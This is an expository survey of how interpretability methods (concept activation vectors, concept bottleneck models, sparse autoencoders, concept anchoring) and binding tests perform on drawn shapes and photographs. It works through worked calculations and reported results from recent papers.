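The rule for the labels may not describe what the network learned, however. If a network trained on "blue or a circle" learned only "blue", it gets the red circles wrong, and "blue" is the correct explanation of the network even though it doesn't explain the labels. A network that labels all sixteen combinations correctly must follow the designer's rule, but it may do so with a lookup table. The rule therefore shows which attributes affect that network's output, but not where or in what form the network stores them.

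A network may also ignore some of what the designer put into the data. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a toy network had to compress 32 known features into eight numbers, with larger penalties for errors on some features than on others. It represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important, so an interpretability method would have been correct not to find those ten.

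### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept such as "striped". Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. The user collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images, runs both through the network up to the chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

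So far this is an ordinary probe. The next step, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), checks whether the network's output responds to the direction. Let a be an image's activations and h(a) the network's output for some class. The slope of the output along the vector is

S = ∇h(a) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Users compare the score with those of vectors fitted to random images to see whether it differs from chance.

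In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Elements, an image set they built for the purpose. Each image holds several objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and a class might be "contains a striped triangle". To recognise this class, a network must detect that the same object is both striped and triangular. For an accurate network, the scores should be high for "striped" and "triangle", and low or insignificant for other concepts.

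The score can depend on the layer. For the class of solid red squares, the vector for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. The positive result is misleading because a cross isn't a square. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers as |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers in which the concept's score is above that of random vectors. Complete agreement gives 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.5, and an even split gives 0. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on photographs. However, 23% of the values on Elements were 0.5 or lower, so testing a single layer is risky.

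To study correlated concepts, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements:

| Version | Link between red and triangle | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | no positive association |
| Second | every red object is a triangle | slightly positive |
| Third | red and triangle occur only together | close to that of a concept with itself |

In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers for the class of striped triangles. In the second, "red" did too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used colour. They attribute the score for "red" to the overlap between the vectors.

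That conclusion is slightly premature, because every red object in the second version is a triangle. A network could therefore use red as extra evidence for "triangle" without misclassifying any such images, and the score for "red" might then be partly correct. Testing the network on a striped red square, a combination missing from its training, would help settle this. If the network classifies it as a striped triangle, it is probably using the colour.

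A vector can also depend on position. When all the example images had stripes on the left, the resulting vector drew mostly on the activations for the left of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues used this to show that a network had learned position mattered. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often didn't differ from chance.

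### When every red object has a border

A simple calculation shows how a correlation between colour and border can get into the vector. Suppose every red object has a border, but only half of the blue objects do. A layer stores colour as one number (1 for red, 0 for blue) and border as another (1 if present, 0 if absent), each with random noise of variance 0.25. Because the layer stores the two attributes separately, any mixing of them in the vector comes from the method.

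Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the variance within the groups. For colour and border, the red objects average (1, 1) and the blue ones (0, 0.5), a difference of (1, 0.5). The variance within the groups is 0.25 for colour. For border it is 0.25 among red objects and 0.5 among blue ones, because only some blue objects have a border, which gives an average of 0.375. The vector for "red" is therefore (1/0.25, 0.5/0.375) = (4, 1.33), so border has a third of the weight of colour.

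The result depends on which blue objects the user compares with the red ones:

| Blue objects in the comparison | Weight on colour | Weight on border |
|---|---|---|
| half with borders | 1 | 0.33 |
| none with borders | 1 | 1 |
| all with borders | 1 | 0 |

If a class's output depends only on the border, its slope along the vector is the vector's weight on border. That weight is positive in the first two rows, so "red" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though the class does not depend on colour. The score counts only the signs of the slopes, so a weight of 0.33 produces the same error as a weight of 1.

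The third comparison removes the problem by matching the two groups on border. Small samples would still give border a little weight, positive in some fits and negative in others, which is one reason to fit the vector many times. Matching also requires blue objects with borders. If red objects, and only red objects, had borders throughout training, a designer can still draw them for the comparison, but the network may have stored red and border as one direction. The third version of Elements suggests that this can happen.

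Nicolson and colleagues also found that the choice of comparison images matters outside toy data. For medical concepts in photographs of skin lesions, vectors fitted against random images separated the two groups with only 50–65% accuracy. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to 60–75%.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept activation vectors explain a network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. Its first part predicts concepts such as "large" and "blue" from the image, and its second part predicts the label from those concepts. A user can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong, which should improve the label prediction. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020.

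Opsahl and Antun made ConceptShapes partly because the usual test, a set of bird photographs, has unreliable concept labels. For about half of the bird images, 15 or more of the 112 concept answers were wrong, which is about as bad as guessing. The models learned the concepts properly on ConceptShapes, so any remaining problem is more likely to come from the model than from the labels.

Opsahl and Antun searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter the predicted class without altering any of the concept answers. They found such changes for 35.5% of test images in a version with five concepts and 26.6% in one with nine. A user would see a different label with the same explanation. This is possible because the second part of the model usually receives a number for each concept. Values of 0.51 and 0.99 may both count as "blue", but they are different inputs.

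In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which requires the number for "large" to predict size but doesn't stop it from holding other information, called leakage. Suppose the number is 2 for large circles, 3 for large squares, −2 for small circles and −3 for small squares. The sign gives the size perfectly, but the distance from zero also gives the shape.

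Leakage also spoils corrections. A common way to set a concept to "present" is to replace its number with the 95th percentile of its training values, which is 3 in the example. If the model mistakes a large circle for a small one, correcting the size changes −2 to 3, which is the code for a large square.

The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for the distance between each number and a fixed target, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty moves large circles and large squares towards the same value. In tests on 3D Shapes, the label was the object's shape. Floor hue, wall hue and viewing angle were left unnamed, and the other attributes were the named concepts. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of uncertainty about those three unnamed attributes that the model's internal code removes, beyond what the named concepts reveal.

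| Model | Floor and wall hue | Viewing angle | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100% |
| Minimal version, weak penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Minimal version, medium penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2% |
| Minimal version, strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1% |

The last column gives the clearest evidence of leakage. The named concepts are the object's size and hue, and in the full image set shape is independent of both. If the experiment kept that independence, a model that relied only on size and hue would have to guess among four shapes and would score about 25%. The standard model's perfect score therefore means that information about shape had leaked through. Shape also leaked through in the weakly penalised model, although its figures for hue and angle are close to zero.

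This is an extreme test, because a model whose concepts carry no information about the label can succeed only by leaking. With better concepts, the model would depend less on leakage. But that dependence can't explain why the standard model kept information about viewing angle, which was of no use for the task.

### Robots with a missing concept

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, test models whose concepts are relevant to the label. They draw robots with nine two-valued body parts. Two of these parts also have subtypes, ten for foot shape and six for hand shape, which gives 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots. A known rule sorts the robots into "Glorps" and "Drents". In the main test, the training images include only six of the ten foot subtypes, while the test images include all ten.

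An ordinary network was right on 88% of the test robots. The table gives the accuracy of the standard concept bottleneck model before and after all its concept predictions were corrected to their true values.

| Concepts given to the model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The ones in the labelling rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list that names only the six foot types seen in training | 77.6% | 85.7% |
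| The same list, with training labels from CLIP instead of the true ones | 71.9% | 53.6% |

Corrections lifted the model's performance above the ordinary network's when it had the right concepts, but it stayed below when the list of concepts was incomplete, because corrections can't supply a missing concept. Even after correction, accuracy was 77% on robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% on the rest.

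Other designs let through information beyond the named concepts, which might have made up for the gap, but none beat the ordinary network on the incomplete list. One of them, which replaces each concept's single number with a longer code, retained the foot shape, but in a form that probes trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably recover when the feet were unfamiliar. Those probes scored between 30% and 90% on unfamiliar feet, while a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet reached 99%.

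In the last row, true answers made the model much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's graded outputs to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no answer had changed. The second part of the model must have relied on the exact numbers, which is the leakage that Almudévar and colleagues describe.

The known rule also shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how much corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

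### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and x̂ the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises total activity, which pushes most features to zero. People then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

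This penalty can favour the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents each of the sixteen combinations as the sum of four vectors, one for each of its values, and that all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. With one feature per value, each image activates four features at strength 1, for a total of 4. With one feature for each pairing of size with colour and one for each pairing of shape with border, each image activates two features. Each activates at strength √2, the length of the sum of two value vectors, so the total is 2√2, or about 2.83.

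| Features | Number needed | Active in each image | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per value | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| One per size–colour pairing and per shape–border pairing | 8 | 2 | 2.83 |
| One per combination | 16 | 1 | 2 |

All three rebuild the activations exactly. The penalty is lowest for the lookup table, even though the layer itself has a perfectly factorised code.

Toy experiments with two colours and two shapes gave similar results. Every input contained one colour and one shape, and a small network stored the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on another. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's activations mostly learned features for combinations, such as "blue square", instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". Changing the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

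Critics replied that the autoencoder receives only the activations, which don't identify the features the experimenters intended. When colour and shape always have the same strength, the activations lie on the diagonals between the two axes, so "blue square" is a good description of them. The problem resembles the rotation that makes a VAE's latent variables unidentifiable. Calling the result an error assumes that the designer's attributes are the only correct ones.

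The reply is convincing when the strengths are equal. When the strengths x and y vary independently between 0 and 1, the points fill a square, but the autoencoders still tended to learn the diagonals. The penalty explains this too, because it averages 1 for separate features (x + y) and 0.94 for diagonal ones (√2 times the larger of x and y).

Inputs that contain a colour without a shape would favour separate features, because the average penalty on such an input is 0.5 with separate features and 0.71 with diagonal ones. Separate features therefore have the lower penalty overall once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single value. In a version where 75% did, the autoencoders found the separate features more often but still not reliably. Since separate features had the lower penalty in that version, training probably got stuck on a worse solution.

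Drawn objects can't provide much evidence of this kind, because only border can be absent.

### What a feature can pick out

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. They ask whether one feature, or several together, can be active on exactly that set, which avoids the question of which features are the true ones. In the basic type of sparse autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. A group of features picks out the region where all of them are active.

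The theorems use the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest region that contains the set and every point between its members. For a finite set of inputs, one feature can pick out a concept exactly when the hull of the concept's members doesn't overlap the hull of the other inputs. A group of features can pick it out exactly when the hull of its members contains none of the other inputs.

If the network represents the sixteen combinations as the corners of a four-dimensional cube, one feature can pick out "blue", "blue square" or "blue or a circle", but "large or blue, but not both" needs two features. A single feature can pick out 1,882 of the 65,536 possible categories. A group of features can pick out any of them, because each feature's flat boundary can cut off one unwanted corner. If the network uses a lookup table instead, a single feature can pick out any category. Finding a feature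 for "blue square" is therefore not evidence for or against separate codes for "blue" and "square".

The theorems establish which features could exist, but not which ones training will find. Zhang and colleagues tested what training finds on clusters of points in a plane, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. For a cluster surrounded by others, one feature reached 0.405 and seven together reached 0.887, as expected, because no single flat boundary can isolate a surrounded cluster. But for an outer cluster that one feature could have isolated, a trained autoencoder's best single feature scored 0.475, and it took three to reach 0.996. A concept may therefore need several features because of its position or only because the autoencoder learned a poor set of them.

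The same experiments produced a false hierarchy among clusters, none of which was a subcategory of another. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Someone who interpreted the features without knowing the true structure might have concluded that the inner concepts were more general. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether sparse autoencoders recover the way a model combines its features or add combinations of their own.

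### Deciding where a concept goes

Instead of searching a trained network for "red", one can choose a place for it during training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this in small autoencoders that compress and redraw single colours. The internal code has four or five numbers and always has length 1. For a few examples labelled "red", the training loss adds

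1 − z · v

where z is the example's code and v is the chosen direction, (1, 0, 0, 0). The term is zero when the code points exactly that way. Another term stops all the codes from crowding together. About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough.

Because the location of "red" in the code is known, it can be removed without a search. One method subtracts the red component from the code while the network runs. The other permanently sets the weights for the first number to zero. The table gives the increase in squared error for each colour. In the second network, an extra term had pushed all the training colours away from the first number, opposing the pull on the examples labelled red.

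| Colour | Component removed | Weights removed | Weights removed, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with mid-grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would average 0.33, so both methods removed red almost completely. Removing the weights in the first network also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, which depended on the same number. Checking only colours similar to red would not have revealed this.

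These are the best cases, because Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each design and picked those with the most selective results. Permanent removal in the second design was also less consistent across runs than subtraction was in the first. All the inputs were plain colours, so the study can't show whether an anchored "red" would work equally well for circles and squares. Anchored networks could still be useful for testing other methods, because the designer knows where the network stores "red" and could check whether a concept activation vector or a sparse autoencoder finds the same direction.

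### Toys that suit the method

A method may pass a toy test because the toy has the structure that the method assumes. In Skirzyński and colleagues' second benchmark, for example, the model has to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and the 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. When the models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of the rest, the concept bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the boards and an ordinary network handled 2.6%.

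The task suits the bottleneck design very well, since the label is whether all 27 answers are yes. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to tasks such as checking forms, where many conditions must also hold at once, but they warn that their figures may be too high for real data. Even here, small errors add up, as they did for image generators. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of valid boards have at least one error.

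Testing with only two colours may likewise make sparse autoencoders look more effective than they are. The change from red to blue can be a single direction, which is what these methods look for, but a full range of hues forms a circle. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), no single feature captures this kind of curved structure, and attempts to reconstruct it from several features are unreliable.

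Toy tests can also be unfairly hard. In the "blue square" experiments, an autoencoder had to recover attributes that its data didn't single out, and in the 3D Shapes test, a bottleneck model received concepts that were useless for its task. A fair test would therefore vary the conditions that each method depends on: how strongly the attributes are correlated, whether the list of concepts is complete, how visible each attribute is, whether its values form a line or a circle, and how many objects share an image.

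A test could also vary the network while keeping the images fixed. Suppose every red object in a set of images has a border and no blue object does. A designer could train two networks on this set plus some blue objects with borders and red objects without them. The designer would label the added images by colour for the first network and by border for the second. If both networks learn their labels, they agree on every original image but use different attributes. If an interpretability method uses only the original images and gives the same explanation for both networks, it must be wrong about at least one.

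By the earlier calculation, concept activation vectors would fail this test. The vector for "red" has equal weights on colour and border when it is fitted to the original images, so it scores 1 in both networks. It would score 1 only in the network that uses colour if it were fitted to red and blue objects that all have borders, provided that the layer represents the two attributes separately.

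## From drawn shapes to pretrained models and photographs

Unlike the small networks in controlled experiments, large pretrained models learn from huge collections of photographs and captions, so nobody knows for certain which combinations of attributes were missing from their training. Drawn objects are still useful for testing these models because the designer knows what each test image contains. Many of the tests put several objects in one image, so they also test binding.

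### Why one object cannot test binding

Suppose a network represents an image as the sum of one code for each object in it. The table compares a factorised code, which here has one number for each value, to a lookup table.

| Image | Red, blue, circle, square | Red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
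| Red circle and blue square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Blue circle and red square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The factorised code is ideal for single objects, but it gives the last two images the same sum. The lookup table can distinguish these images but can't generalise to held-out combinations. A network can do both if it stores a separate factorised code for each object or region instead of adding the codes together.

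Images of one object can't reveal binding errors, because every value in them belongs to that object. Images of two objects can't reveal them either if the objects differ in only one attribute, because swapping their values for that attribute gives the same pair. In general, if two objects differ in d attributes, 2^(d−1) different pairs of objects contain the same values. That is two pairs when d is 2, and eight when the objects differ in size, colour, shape and border. A binding test therefore needs objects that differ in at least two attributes, and wrong answers that swap values between them.

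### Swapped labels

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, built such a test from rendered solids in four shapes and eight colours. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on some of the 32 combinations and tested them on others. The models were CLIP, which encodes images and captions separately, ViLT, which processes the two together, and Diffusion Classifier, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion as a classifier.

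When an image contained one object, the models chose from all 32 labels. When it contained two objects, which always differed in both shape and colour, the models had to choose a label that described one of them. The easier version of the two-object task included two wrong labels. The harder version included four, two of which swapped the objects' attributes, such as "yellow cone" and "cyan cube" for a yellow cube next to a cyan cone. The table gives accuracy on the held-out test combinations.

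| Model after further training | One object | Two objects, no swapped labels | Two objects, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.2% | 80.2% | 23.4% |
| ViLT | 77.2% | 99.3% | 83.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 99.5% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 3.1% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

A model that recognised every colour and shape but not their pairing could score 33% by ruling out the two unrelated labels and guessing among the other three. CLIP scored 34% before the extra training. The training raised its accuracy on familiar combinations from 22% to 75% but lowered it to 23% on held-out ones. Because that held-out score is below 33%, some of the error may come from a preference for labels CLIP had trained on, and not only from a failure to bind colour to shape.

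The scores for one object don't predict those for two. ViLT was the worst of the three with one object and the best with two, although it had far fewer labels to choose from with two. Diffusion Classifier scored 73% on held-out combinations but 52% on familiar ones, so the 73% is hard to interpret.

"Held-out" also has a weaker meaning here than in controlled training. Pearson and colleagues kept these combinations out of the extra training, but the models' original training may have included many red cubes. CLIP recognised 87% of the held-out single objects before any extra training.

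### Why CLIP finds so few drawn images

*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* gives CLIP a harder task. Each image contains three coloured shapes, chosen from six shapes and seven colours, which makes 13,244 possible images. Given a caption such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon", CLIP ranked the correct image first only 3.5% of the time and in the top ten 21.3%.

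CLIP's score is so low that it must have trouble identifying the shapes and colours themselves, as well as binding them. There are 56 ways to choose three shapes and 84 ways to choose three colours, with repeats allowed, so the images contain 56 × 84 = 4,704 different collections of values if we ignore the pairing. A system that identified every value but guessed the pairing would find the right image 4,704/13,244, or about 36%, of the time. CLIP scored lower than this, and it most often confused pentagons and hexagons.

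Fitting a linear map from the caption embeddings to the image embeddings raised the score to 72.3%. Unless the map had memorised the test pairs, the image embeddings must contain information about the pairing that CLIP's ordinary comparison with captions doesn't use.

The paper's own methods compare the objects one by one and improve the results a lot, but they take each image's contents from its annotations, so the improvement isn't evidence about what CLIP extracts from the pixels. The paper also reports results for a second model, SigLIP, but SigLIP's baseline scores match CLIP's to the decimal, so they are poor evidence that the finding holds for other models.

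### Concept vectors from drawn shapes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually keep more spatial detail than CLIP's single embedding. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies three such models. In each, an encoder turns a test image into 256 codes for different parts of the picture, and a language model then processes these codes together with the question.

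Savietto and colleagues looked for directions in the codes that represent six colours, and later all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. Their most successful method takes many images of, say, a red shape in different positions and averages the relevant codes. It then subtracts the overall average and scales the result to length 1. To test whether the model uses these concept vectors, they changed every code h in an image:

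h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B

This removes the part of h that points along one vector, such as "red", and adds the same amount of another, such as "blue". They tried it on 60 photographs, ten for each colour, and asked the model what colour the object in each one was. The table shows how often the answer changed to the new colour.

| Method for finding the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
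|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, restricted to a few dimensions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average of codes | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The averages came from drawings with a single shade of each colour, but they worked on photographs with varied shades and lighting. This is good evidence that the models represent colour similarly in drawn shapes and real flowers. The ordinary probes mostly failed, so a direction that detects a colour is not necessarily one the model uses.

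Savietto and colleagues tested whole combinations only on drawn images. When they replaced a red square with a blue triangle, for example, the model's answer had to include the triangle, omit the square and leave a third object unchanged. The averages produced this result in 78% of cases for Qwen, 36% for InternVL and 75% for Gemma.

Two combinations had more similar vectors if they shared a colour or a shape. Savietto and colleagues predicted that this similarity would cause mistakes in crowded images. They showed the models 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether, for example, a purple heart was present. They then grouped the images by how similar the requested object's vector was to that of the most similar other object. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the object was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

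These correlations overstate how well overlap predicts individual errors, because grouping the images averages out most of the variation. Crowding could also produce some of the effect. If the other objects are random, each has a 10 in 35 chance of sharing the purple heart's colour or shape, so with ten of them the chance that at least one does is about 97%. A fairer test would compare images with the same number of objects.

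A second task gives better evidence that the vectors matter, because it doesn't depend on shared attributes. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Similarity between colour vectors predicted the models' confidence with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the colour wheel. The two measures predicted which square a model chose about equally well.

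### Overall geometry and binding

Many training methods try to spread a network's embeddings evenly in all directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tests whether encoders with more evenly spread embeddings are better at binding. They may not be, because the spread does not depend on which image has which embedding. If an encoder places the sixteen combinations of size, colour, shape and border at the corners of a four-dimensional cube, reassigning the images to different corners leaves the overall spread exactly the same, but neighbouring corners may no longer differ in a single attribute.

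The test required an encoder to match an image with another that had the same shapes in the same positions but different colours. It therefore tests whether encoders bind shape to position, not shape to colour. Across 26 pretrained encoders, three measures of how evenly the embeddings were spread had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.11 with accuracy.

A measure of the encoder's sensitivity did much better. The Jacobian of an encoder records how each number in the embedding changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its singular values σᵢ give the strength of the response to different patterns of change, and

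effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

estimates how many such patterns matter. Four equal singular values give 4, while one of 1 and three of 0.1 give about 1.6. The correlation between effective rank and binding accuracy was 0.69.

That figure depends heavily on three encoders, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV, which had the three highest accuracies and the three highest effective ranks. They are also the only ones tested that use the ResNet-50 architecture. Without these three, the correlation calculated from Chung and Kim's published figures is about 0.46. The accuracies, the highest of which was 44.6%, are hard to judge because Chung and Kim give the chance level as 25% in one place and describe 13% as near chance in another.

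Effective rank also predicted results on photographs. Among 13 versions of CLIP, it had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a correct caption and one with a small change, such as two swapped objects. ImageNet accuracy, a standard measure of how well a model names objects in photographs, had a similar correlation of 0.67. When Chung and Kim tested each measure while controlling for the other and for architecture, only effective rank remained statistically significant, although 13 models are few for such an analysis.

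Chung and Kim's result is compatible with Savietto and colleagues', because one study compares the overall spread of embeddings across encoders and the other compares the vectors for particular objects within a model.

### Matched simulations and photographs

The comparisons so far change both the images and the task. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) kept the task and the attributes the same. They took more than a million photographs of physical objects moved by a robot arm, varying seven attributes that include colour, shape, size and position. They also made two simulated versions of the same scenes. The collection, called MPI3D, matches artificial images to real ones more closely than the CelebA checks on image generators do.

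Disentanglement models trained on the simulated images transferred poorly to the photographs. Choosing a method and its settings on the simulated images, then training on the photographs, worked much better. A simulation can therefore help in deciding how to train a network, even if the network still has to learn from real images.

The close match probably matters, because settings in Locatello and colleagues' study transferred well mainly between nearly identical image sets. As in a drawn concept space, the experimenters chose the attributes in MPI3D's photographs and varied them independently. The photographs can test whether results hold under real light and with real cameras, but not whether they hold for the attributes of natural objects.

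### Finding the attribute that a set of images shares

*Show Me Examples* (Stracke, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same task first to drawn attributes and then to natural categories. A model receives a set of images that share something, plus a separate query image. If the set contains circles of different colours, sizes and positions, the relevant attribute is shape, so given a red square as the query, the model should draw new squares of any colour. If the set instead contains red objects of different shapes, the model should draw red objects for the same query.

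Their model first reads the whole set and produces a few directions d₁, …, d_k. It then keeps only the part of the query's embedding e that lies along them:

e′ = Σᵢ (e · dᵢ) dᵢ

An image generator draws new pictures from e′. In the successful examples with drawn shapes, these pictures keep the relevant attribute and vary the others. Stracke and colleagues report no accuracy for this part, so it is only a demonstration.

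The experiments on photographs used ImageNet categories arranged in a tree, from broad groups such as animals down to breeds of dog. On the animal part of the tree, the model drew something from the correct branch 55.7% of the time, averaged over concepts, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method trained on the same task. Replacing two of the five context images with random ones lowered the model's accuracy, averaged differently, from 60.2% to 39.8%, so it was using the context images and not just copying the query.

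Stracke and colleagues also gave Google image models from 2025 a simpler version of the task, in which the query showed two things and the set indicated which one to draw. The models chose correctly 40% to 46% of the time, no better than picking at random. Stracke and colleagues' own model reached 93%, but it had trained on this kind of task. The result is also too old to show what current image models can do.

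### One example and a few counterexamples

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, gave models one image of an unfamiliar concept and a few images of things that were not examples of it. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that seeing one thing a word applies to doesn't settle what the word means.

With sixteen combinations, the most useful counterexamples are those most similar to the positive example. If the only positive example is a large blue square with a border, 15 conjunctions of its four values fit it. A counterexample that shares m of those values rules out the 2^m − 1 conjunctions made only from the shared values. A large red circle without a border shares only "large", so it rules out one conjunction. A large red square with a border shares three values and rules out seven, leaving eight that all include "blue". Similar counterexamples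 were also the most useful for people who used focusing in Bruner and colleagues' card task.

Ogata and colleagues tested this first with artificial images of animals that varied in shape, texture and pattern. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on members and non-members of the concept, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748 with no information about the kind of rule to look for, and 0.904 when the instructions named the three attributes and stated that a single value defined the concept. GPT-6.1 Terra improved from 0.714 to 0.886.

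However, the first instructions leave some answers ambiguous. Even when the counterexamples rule out texture alone and pattern alone, the concept could still be a shape combined with a pattern. A model that answers "no" to an animal with the right shape and a different pattern may be reasoning correctly and still be marked wrong.

The controlled images also allowed Ogata and colleagues to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. They replaced the images with written lists of attributes, using either the model's own descriptions or the true ones. For InternVL3.5 38B, the true descriptions raised the score from 0.681 to 0.959, so most of its errors came from misreading the images. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the true descriptions raised the score only from 0.714 to 0.777. The model scored 1.000 when given the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

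The second test used photographs of 297 species that biologists had described since 2025, so the models were unlikely to know these species. The table compares the two tests under the instructions that give no information about the kind of rule.

| Model | Artificial animals | New species |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.852 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.834 |
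| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.584 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.551 | 0.854 |
| DINOv2, overall similarity only | 0.608 | 0.755 |

Every model did better on the photographs, and the large gap between the commercial models and the others almost disappeared. Real species usually differ in many ways at once, so a model can often succeed without finding the defining attribute. DINOv2's score supports this explanation, because that method only checks whether a new image is more similar to the positive example than to the counterexamples. Scores on controlled images therefore poorly predict how well these models recognise species, but they reveal differences in reasoning that scores on the photographs don't.

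### What drawn spaces leave out

Natural categories form hierarchies. A tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, whereas "red" and "square" are on the same level. In Ogata and colleagues' test of new species, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 when the counterexamples came from the same phylum, a very broad group, but 0.757 when they came from the same genus. A single accuracy for "recognising species" would therefore depend mostly on the level from which the tester drew the counterexamples.

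A space with one object per image can't include relations such as "left of". Pearson and colleagues tested models on these relations using pairs of shapes. CLIP chose the correct label for 94% of the held-out arrangements when none of the wrong labels reversed the true arrangement. When two of the four wrong labels reversed it, CLIP's accuracy fell to 35% and Diffusion Classifier's to 38%, close to the 33% expected from a model that recognises the shapes but ignores their order. After training on the relations, Stable Diffusion put the cylinder on the left whether the prompt specified a cylinder to the left or to the right of a cone. The experiment used only 440 training images, so it can't show whether more training would fix this.

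Many natural attributes also depend on one another. Breed applies only if the object is an animal such as a dog, just as border colour applies only if a shape has a border. Other attributes are correlated, and that correlation was enough to make the models in Träuble and colleagues' experiments mix them.

Designers of synthetic datasets usually include every value equally often, but many values in real collections are rare. Stracke and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the context sets came from categories absent from training. Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 47.6%, so the model could still use unfamiliar examples, but less reliably.

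Finally, the designer's labels are correct by definition, but people can disagree about what a photograph shows. Rendered scenes can be ambiguous too. Pearson and colleagues left out "in front of" and "behind" because people often found it hard to tell which object was further forward. Researchers also test concept bottleneck models on bird photographs, some of which have wrong labels, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

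### Why simple failures still matter

Success with drawn shapes is weak evidence of success elsewhere, because drawn shapes leave out so much. Failure can be stronger evidence, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If a model recognises red circles and blue squares on their own but can't tell which colour goes with which shape when both are present, it doesn't have a general ability to bind features.

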